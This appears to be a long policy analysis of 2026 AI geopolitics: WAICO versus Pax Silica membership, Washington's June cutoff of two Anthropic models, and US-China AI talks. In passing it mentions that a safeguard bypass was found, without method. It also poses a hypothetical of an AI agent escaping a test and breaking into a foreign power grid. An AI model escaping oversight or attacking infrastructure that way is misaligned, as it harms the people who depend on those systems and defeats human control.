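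### Who belongs to which group

SESEC lists 37 WAICO members, made up of the 29 founders and eight countries that signed soon afterwards. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Dominica (not the Dominican Republic) signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day.

Of the nine new members that Stanciuc counted by 19 August, eight had signed two weeks before Reuters revealed the draft letter. So at most one country could have joined in defiance of the letter by then, and the difference between 37 and 38 members could also be a counting error.

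On the American side, Helberg told IANS on 26 June that Pax Silica had 24 members and that 35 countries had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Italy signed the Declaration at the end of July, bringing the total to 25 states, and the European Union has also signed. The Netherlands takes part without having signed, while Canada, Estonia and Taiwan are observers. Middle East AI News wrote in June that Pax Silica had expanded to 35 countries, but 35 is the number of countries that had signed the statement.

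The table shows the membership in early December 2026. It places Russia in Europe, although SESEC counts it under Asia.

| Region | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia, Australia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Australia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Central and South Asia | **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | India, **Kazakhstan** |
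| Middle East | Iran, Oman | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | None |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, United States |

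Kazakhstan is the only country in both columns. Adding the Netherlands, the observers and every member of the European Union does not change this, since none of them has joined WAICO. At least one online list also marks Singapore as a WAICO member, but Singapore is not among SESEC's 37, and its government was still considering the invitation in September.

Kazakhstan also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, so it is on all three lists. Japan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on both American lists, and presumably so are most other Pax Silica members. Bahrain signed only the statement.

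About ten other signatories of the statement are outside Pax Silica, and one or more of them could be in WAICO. The copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published does not name the signatories, and the ministry's account of the summit mentions only "35 countries and regions". An overlap would embarrass Washington but, as with Bahrain, would not meet the letter's condition.

Only one country belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, but Pax Silica will want to recruit some other WAICO members. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. Malaysia and Vietnam assemble and test chips for companies around the world, Indonesia mines more nickel than any other country, and Brazil produces most of the world's niobium. Under a strict rule against dual membership, Washington would lose only one member today, but Pax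 Silica also could not recruit any of these countries unless they first left WAICO.

The split also divides regions whose economies depend on one another. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, are in WAICO, and two are in Pax Silica. A chip made in Singapore may go to Malaysia for packaging. To secure that route, Pax Silica will have to work with a WAICO member, whether or not it lets one join.

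## Can Washington ask for exclusivity when it can cut off its models?

A government that stays out of WAICO gives up some training places, a seat on the Council and goodwill in Beijing. Many governments could accept that in return for something dependable. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ended foreign access to two of the most capable American models in one evening, and the quoted lines of the State Department's draft letter contain no assurance that this won't happen again.

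### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

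Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

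The ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some of its own employees were also foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that even a company that knew its customers' nationalities would have had trouble blocking only foreigners, because many businesses build models into their own software. An American salesman and a contractor in India may send their questions through the same connection. Customers lost Anthropic's newest models but could still use its older, less capable ones.

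Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it no specific details in writing. It considered the weakness narrow and said that other public models could already do what the demonstration showed. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to every company. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

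Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem small, but the government was not neutral either. Earlier in the year it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said this animosity might mean OpenAI or Google would never get the same treatment. A partner government could not tell from outside whether it had lost the models because of a grave danger or a domestic quarrel, so it could not estimate how often such a cutoff might happen.

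On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He wrote in a letter that safeguards were now good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but British companies still could not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, the version most foreign customers had been using.

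Lutnick lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguard. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

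Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced the same day that access to Mythos 5 was also back, but on 30 June it had restored that model only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing Glasswing's foreign members with the government. So foreign defenders waited longest for Mythos 5, the version that would have helped them most. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had set back allies' cyber capabilities, which counts against Helberg's claim that careful release protects them.

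### How a private letter could close a model

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that lists the item, the countries it can't be sent to without a licence, and any exceptions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular transactions. The bureau sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about chips for China. The letter is private and takes effect at once, so other governments get no warning and depend on the company or a leak to learn its terms.

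The deemed-export rule extended the restriction to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick's letter had no such exemption until 26 June.

Neither tool seems to fit a model that people use over the internet. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on servers. Reddie describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over such use, which suggests that at least some members thought the bureau lacked that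 power.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other was a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

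The second ground is more revealing for Pax Silica. A regulation about a few hostile countries would have given Lutnick a natural reason to exempt friendly ones, but he did not exempt them. The difficulty of checking nationality explains only part of this, since the list of 26 June showed that he could exempt organisations by name. He could have included a Japanese bank or Germany's cybersecurity agency.

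Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls within about a week, which may have left the court with little to decide. Commerce can try to impose such controls again unless a judge rejects its reading of the law or Congress settles the matter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which the bureau would publish technical thresholds for models in a temporary category of the control list. This would also help partners, who could see which models were at risk and ask for an exemption in advance.

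### What partners could count on in August

When Reuters reported the draft letter on 14 August, no export controls were in force on either Anthropic model. But the department had kept the power to reimpose them, and the White House had just finished setting up a second way to influence who gets new models and when.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, set out the procedure:

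1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order describes the scheme as voluntary and says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. It does not define "trusted partner" or mention allies. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States get defensive tools and, where appropriate, the covered models.

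Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models and does not restrict open models after their release. The White House decided not to publish it, so companies and allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Axios' sources could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

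OpenAI had already gone through something similar when officials asked it to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

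### Is it a licensing system?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank is critical of Trump, but people elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from a think tank that favours technological progress, calls the voluntary programme "de facto involuntary". McGuire also thought the Anthropic order showed the scheme was mandatory in practice, though he credited officials with recognising a real danger.

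The legal objection is that a president cannot create a licensing system by executive order. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a basis in statute. This is probably right about an open attempt, but it assumes that a developer would sue. Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get a company faster and better results than litigation. If developers ask for approval because they fear an is-informed letter, the question may never reach a court.

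"Licensing" therefore describes the effect on the few leading companies reasonably well, even if the law contains no licence. The evidence is still thin, mainly one ban and one short delay in the same month, and neither company tested the government by refusing. For a foreign government, a real licensing system might be an improvement, because it would have published criteria and probably a right of appeal, and a treaty or trade agreement could refer to it.

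The position was not much clearer by the end of the year. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments among the unknowns. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding the details. No second order like the one against Anthropic seems to have become public, so partners have had several months without a ban but have no new promise.

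### Europe joined while the ban was in force

Washington's power to cut off its models did not make it an unacceptable partner for the European Union, which joined Pax Silica in June. A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign the Declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), and the Commission announced the signature two days later. At the time, no European could use Fable 5. Jewish Insider reported that Helberg told the summit Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had also joined.

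The dates weaken this evidence. The member states' representatives had approved the EU's participation on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and ministers were due to confirm it on 8 June. Anthropic had not yet released the models that Washington would ban. The signature therefore shows only that the order did not make the Commission abandon a plan that 27 governments had already agreed to. The Commission might not have made the same plan after 12 June.

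Italy is a slightly better case. It signed at the end of July, after its government had seen both the ban and its reversal. But by then the models were available again, and Helberg had suggested in June that Italy would join.

The EU joined on conditions. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission assured member states in a statement that the Declaration was not legally binding and left the EU free to make its own rules. France wanted to know how the coalition would fit with the G7, and some governments feared that Washington would use it to divide them. The Commission also intended to ask the United States to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips "without any export restrictions", a commitment it traced to a joint statement of August 2025.

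That request supports the critics' argument about exclusivity. The EU wanted an assurance of supply before it joined a group that did not demand exclusivity, and before anyone had cut it off from a model. It would presumably want at least as much in return for promising exclusivity. However, the Agence Europe account mentions only chips, and in early June few people would have thought to ask for a guarantee about models.

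Partners could find the coalition harder to leave than to join. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) argues that money paid into a joint fund, shared training courses and the fear of looking unreliable would tie the EU to the coalition without any legal duty. If so, Washington might get much of the loyalty it wants by waiting while partners invest more in joint projects. A letter demanding exclusivity now would make them choose while most still have little to lose.

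### Building and buying something else

Europe was also trying to depend less on American companies. In the month the EU joined Pax Silica, the Commission published a plan for European cloud services and AI data centres, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the chip industry's association. The plan need not conflict with joining Pax Silica, because a government can secure its chip supply with American help and use the chips in its own data centres. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, however, describes the two as contradictory.

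The plan predated the Anthropic order, but the order gave the plan's supporters an example. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI. These remarks, Macron's promise of more money for French AI and Carney's call to diversify show that the ban affected what politicians said, but there is much less evidence that it changed what they bought.

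Companies had reason to react sooner than governments because they could lose a tool in the middle of a working day. HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of an important model. But the easiest replacement for Fable 5 in June was an older Anthropic model, followed by one from OpenAI or Google. A customer that switched among these was better protected against an order aimed at one company but remained just as exposed to American policy.

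RANE warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This is plausible for customers who were already undecided. Customers who needed the best available model had no equivalent to switch to, which probably explains why the political anger did not cause a visible rush away from American suppliers.

### Who is a trusted partner?

American officials and their allies have used the phrase "trusted partner" for at least four different things, and none of the texts connects them.

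| Where the phrase appears | Who chooses | What a partner gets | Does it include foreign governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Unstated | Signatories will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology | Probably |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Developers and the US government | Early access to covered frontier models | Unstated |
| G7 talks, June 2026 | Under discussion | Access to advanced American models | Yes, that was the purpose |
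| Lutnick's letter, 26 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Mythos 5 without a licence | None known |

Only the G7 idea could have answered the partners' complaint. If Washington had agreed with its closest allies on a list of foreign agencies, banks and power companies that would keep their access during an emergency, it could have restricted a dangerous model without cutting off its allies. The executive order left room for this because it does not limit trusted partners to Americans. Lutnick's letter, which named organisations and covered their foreign staff, could have served as a template.

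Macron expected progress within weeks, but seven weeks after the Evian summit Axios still could not say whether foreign governments would qualify. Conner was asking much the same question in October. A confidential arrangement with one or two close allies is possible, since the framework itself is secret, but it cannot reassure most partners if they do not know about it.

Such a scheme would also have different members from Pax Silica. The G7 includes France, which has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration as a state, and Canada, which is only an observer. Pax Silica includes Kazakhstan and Paraguay, which Washington would be unlikely to trust with a model like Mythos 5. If access to frontier models depends on security practices, checking those practices would be better than relying on membership of a supply-chain coalition.

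### Is China a safer supplier?

Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese open-weight model that a foreign finance ministry has already downloaded, so in this one respect the model is safer than Fable 5. Reddie notes that American controls have not covered open-weight models because governments cannot contain a file after its publication.

The ministry still needs chips to run the model and engineers to maintain it, and the best chips come from companies that Washington regulates. It also has to check the software itself. If it uses the Chinese developer's website instead of downloading the weights, it has no protection against being cut off, because the developer can close an account as easily as Anthropic can.

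How much capability the ministry gives up depends on the task. When Anthropic reviewed the demonstration that had worried officials, it found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, so a Chinese model would have been good enough for that job. But Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses. This is where the ban hurt allies most, and where a substitute would fall furthest short.

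Beijing could reduce China's advantage by limiting foreign access to its most powerful models. Chen reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering such limits, but the report does not establish that they adopted any. If they did, a country that relied on downloaded Chinese models might find them outdated within a year or so.

Beijing would have a similar reason to Washington's for doing this. McGuire thought that if officials took the Anthropic episode at face value, they could not permit an open version of Mythos, and he wondered whether they would tell open-source developers to stop when their models reached that level. Chinese officials may come to the same view once their own companies' models are that good at finding weaknesses in software, including Chinese software. A government choosing between the two suppliers should therefore not assume that today's difference will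 last.

Washington could also offer partners the same protection that China does. The August framework leaves open models alone after their release, and American companies have published weights that partners such as Kazakhstan already use. These models cannot match the best closed ones, but a partner that kept one in reserve could continue essential work during a ban. This would support Kratsios's promise that American technology belongs to the country that buys it, which the order against Anthropic contradicted.

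### Has membership ever secured access?

No country is publicly known to have kept access to a frontier model because it belonged to Pax Silica. The June order treated all foreigners alike, although Britain, Japan and other founders had been members for six months. The first exemptions went to American organisations. Customers in Brazil and Britain regained access to Fable 5 on the same day, 1 July.

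The closest thing to a benefit is an exemption from licences for advanced chips, which the United Arab Emirates received but Israel, another member, did not. There are no reports that a member has demanded a model, or that Washington has granted one, under the Declaration's promise to "endeavor to provide access".

One change since June could make Pax Silica membership more valuable. HSF Kramer reports that during the ban Anthropic updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If developers can reliably check these, Commerce could close a model to some countries but not others. That would make it practical to exempt Pax Silica members, and the State Department could offer the exemption in exchange for staying out of WAICO. The same system would let Washington exclude a single country that displeased it, so members would want the exemption in writing.

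Washington could realistically make promises about how it uses its power to cut off models, though no responsible government would promise never to withdraw a dangerous one, and Anthropic itself accepts that the state should be able to block one. It could tell partner governments in confidence why it is banning a model, give hospitals and power grids a few days to switch to another, and include allied cyber defenders in the first exemptions alongside American ones. The UAE's Sharaf asked for something similar in July, when he called for trusted partners to have a part in the process. Washington would keep its controls, and these promises would give partners a better reason to consider an exclusive commitment than anything in the quoted lines of the draft letter.

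## Can Washington negotiate with Beijing while pressing others to stay away?

The American official who defended the draft letter told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Five weeks after Reuters published that remark, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed trade and AI with a Chinese delegation in New York for about eight hours. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and in Shenzhen in November. According to American accounts, they agreed both times to cooperate on the risks of AI.

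Governments that Washington wanted to keep out of WAICO could follow these meetings in the news. Washington and Beijing have published very little about what they agreed, so it is hard to judge whether those governments had a fair complaint.

### Four months to arrange a meeting

Bessent first gave the talks a narrow purpose. According to Chen, Bessent said in May that they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and that meetings could start within four to eight weeks. The meetings started about four months after his statement.

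While Bessent was talking about terrorists, Beijing had a longer list of topics, mostly about American controls. Analysts told Chen that Beijing wanted to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether Washington would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

One of Chen's sources added that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. The two governments' previous attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone wrong on this point. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Chinese side also objected strongly to American controls on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs.

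Preparations in July did not suggest that AI was the priority. At the end of the month, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, spoke by video with Vice Premier He Lifeng for more than an hour. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* quotes parts of Bessent's written statement about the call, which deal with rare earths, farm products and two new boards for trade and investment but do not mention AI.

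By 16 September Bessent had widened the agenda. He told Curi and Caputo (2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*) that Washington was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models. The administration had meanwhile rejected calls from the AI industry to slow development, arguing that the United States was in a race with China.

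### New York and Washington

Bessent and Greer met He at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on Sunday 20 September. Li Chenggang, a newly promoted Chinese trade negotiator, also attended, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent wanted the two countries to share a view of "common goals and common threats", Sedensky reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent* (2026).

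The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI. Most of what outsiders know about what was discussed comes from Bessent, who later told Brown that the talks had covered AI agents acting out of control and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological attacks (*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026).

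An alert system might be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into the computers of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick warning from Washington could keep Beijing from retaliating. But in giving it, Washington would also admit a failure and reveal something about the model, so officials would be tempted to wait until they were sure.

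Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

They issued separate texts. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and Beijing's version followed on 26 September in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two differ slightly. The American version, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed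 to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

The difference in names may be trivial, but it suggests that the officials had not settled a common text line by line, as a formal agreement would have required. The evening before the two lists appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". That was still true after the lists appeared, if a formal agreement means a document that both governments signed.

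Neither list explains how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. A week later, Brown still described the notification process as something Bessent planned to propose. Bessent may have given that interview before the summit, or he may have been referring to the detailed procedure. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

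### Has a formal session taken place?

The two governments have officially discussed AI at least once since May, at the New York meeting that China's commerce ministry counted as their first under the trade mechanism. Both lists also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that this meeting counted as the first.

The new AI dialogue did not exist yet when officials met in New York. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that they discussed whether to create a formal one. AI was one item in a long day on tariffs, rare earths and preparations for the summit, and the officials named in the reports work on finance and trade. Both delegations came from the economic side of government, which avoided the mismatch of 2024. But unless engineers attended without being reported, the meeting did not provide the technical discussion that China was said to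 want.

There is no public report of a separate session in November, and two days before the Shenzhen summit the governments had still not announced a date for one. IANS, drawing on the South Korean agency Yonhap, took "the next exchange" to mean the Trump–Xi meeting itself. That reading fits Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, in which he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If IANS is right, the second exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered farm exports, the trade balance and Iran.

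Experts may have met confidentially, but the two governments had little reason to hide a meeting, since both had announced it in advance and would have wanted to show progress.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent's speech gave the fullest description of what Washington wanted. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

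Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The tone was very warm, with a brief hug and some hand-holding (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They still differed in public on AI, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

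The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted people to take part in every military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

This understanding is broader than what Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves every target or a general approves a campaign and software picks the targets. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

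| Subject | Where it is recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Separate American and Chinese lists, September | Participants, agenda, dates after November |
| Channel for AI incidents | The same two lists | Staff, threshold for an alert, what happens next |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Any Chinese confirmation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's CNBC interview, 20 November | An agreed text, a definition of "involved", any way to check |

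The only commitments that both governments are known to have put in writing are therefore to keep talking and to set up a channel.

### Does the dialogue concede what the letter denies?

The talks and WAICO mostly cover different issues. Bessent and He discussed runaway agents, attacks by non-state actors and alerts, which mainly concern the few companies that build frontier models and the governments responsible for them. WAICO's priorities are training, matching buyers with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. Laos, for example, has no frontier model that could cause an incident, so it would gain little from a hotline.

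The American talks and WAICO's work are most alike on testing. If a WAICO working group compared ways of checking a medical model for errors, Kazakh officials would be doing with China roughly what Bessent hopes to do. The American talks involve more dangerous models, so if anything they require more caution about what each side reveals.

The dialogue, however, does not make Washington a member of any organisation. It has no council, no observers and no platform that might steer buyers towards Huawei. Under the quoted lines of the letter, Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and still hold its own talks with Beijing on AI risks, as Washington does.

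The stronger complaint is about the letter's reasoning. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" is an argument against treating one's dealings with rival powers as separate matters. Bessent treated them as separate when he defended the Shenzhen understanding, telling CNBC that the United States and China would go on competing for supremacy in AI but that their agreement on military uses had "nothing to do with competition". A Kazakh minister could use the same reasoning to say that selling minerals to Americans has nothing to do with sending students to Shanghai.

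Washington could answer that it is better able than Kazakhstan to keep its dealings with China separate from sensitive technology. American companies own the technology at stake and the government can control what they share, whereas Kazakhstan hosts chips that others own or supply. This is a good reason to inspect a Kazakh data centre, but a weaker one to object to the students.

Bessent's remark about "bifurcation" is also awkward for the State Department, though he did not define the word. If he meant that American and Chinese AI would develop under separate rules and no longer work together, a letter telling 34 governments to choose a side would help bring that about. He may have meant something milder, since in November he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which two governments can do even while leading rival blocs.

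Trump's position in Shenzhen offers another way to reconcile the two policies. He rejected global regulation of AI but, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding with Xi on its military use. He seems willing to accept limits he negotiates with one other president, but not rules a global body makes for everyone. WAICO's aims include global governance, so it would be the kind of body he objects to.

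The Trump administration has not always objected to multilateral rules. Curi and Caputo recall that at the G7 in June, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, with Bessent standing beside the president. The administration appears to object mainly to China leading such efforts. That is a normal objection for a rival, but it gives a third country less reason to agree than an objection on principle would.

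The dialogue also leaves those third countries out. The published descriptions of the incident channel provide only for messages between Washington and Beijing. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals in Jakarta, Indonesia would want to know quickly what the model could do and how to stop it, but nothing in the two lists obliges either power to pass on a warning. WAICO's announced priorities do not include alerts either, so joining it would not solve the problem today. But a government in that position has a legitimate reason to want a seat in some forum with China, and telling it to leave the matter to Washington does little to address that.

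George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. If Singapore arranged its own alerts with Beijing, it would be following the American example, and the quoted lines of the letter would not forbid it.

### No sign that WAICO came up

None of the public accounts of the New York, Washington or Shenzhen meetings mentions WAICO or the draft letter. The Chinese list from September is detailed enough to include the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, but does not mention WAICO, which Xi had presented in Shanghai two months earlier.

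This is only weak evidence about the private conversations, because the same list covers AI in three sentences. The Chinese embassy had already complained publicly about the letter, and He or Xi could have raised it privately. Still, if Beijing had wanted to make the talks conditional on Washington dropping its demand, it would probably have made that known, and the accounts mention no such condition.

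The choice of negotiators made it easier to leave WAICO out of the dialogue. Bessent and Greer handled AI with China alongside tariffs, while the State Department was responsible for Pax Silica and the letter. Leaving WAICO out also matches the advice in the Brookings commentary. Two days before China founded WAICO, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the Chinese organisation and the American-led effort discussed at the G7 proceed, if at all, "on separate tracks" from the dialogue.

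### Pressure on Chinese companies

Washington did not suspend its pressure on Chinese technology while it prepared for the talks or after they began.

| 2026 | Diplomacy with Beijing | Pressure on China |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Reuters reports that Bessent will lead AI talks in September | Bessent accuses Chinese developers of using American models; Greer says agencies are considering trade measures |
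| Late July | Bessent and Greer hold a preparatory call with He | The administration announces plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters |
| 20–25 September | Talks in New York; summit in Washington | No new measure reported from the meetings |
| 15–16 November | Final days before the Shenzhen summit | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration; Commerce tightens access to AI chips |
| 19–20 November | Trump and Xi meet; Bessent announces the military understanding | Bessent endorses the chip limits and calls Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" |

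In July, Bessent was leading the planned talks while also threatening, at least by implication, the companies whose models they would be about. When a television interviewer asked him about the talks, he complained that American officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models in many Chinese ones, and called this unacceptable. He presumably meant signs that Chinese developers had trained their systems on the answers of American ones, which American companies regard as copying. He did not specify a penalty, but he said officials would be looking at the matter "in the coming days or weeks".

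A person familiar with the July video call was blunter, telling Axios that "China's continued escalations will have consequences". The person also accused Beijing of adopting measures that put American firms at risk and of trying to deter American action on national security. So China was applying pressure too, and its restrictions on rare earths were still on the agenda in September.

Washington also kept some Chinese companies off a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Chen reported in July that they included the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others, all of which officials had flagged as security risks. The decision shows that controls and diplomacy affect each other, whatever officials say about keeping them separate. It does not prove that the AI talks had an influence, since a trade truce was also at stake.

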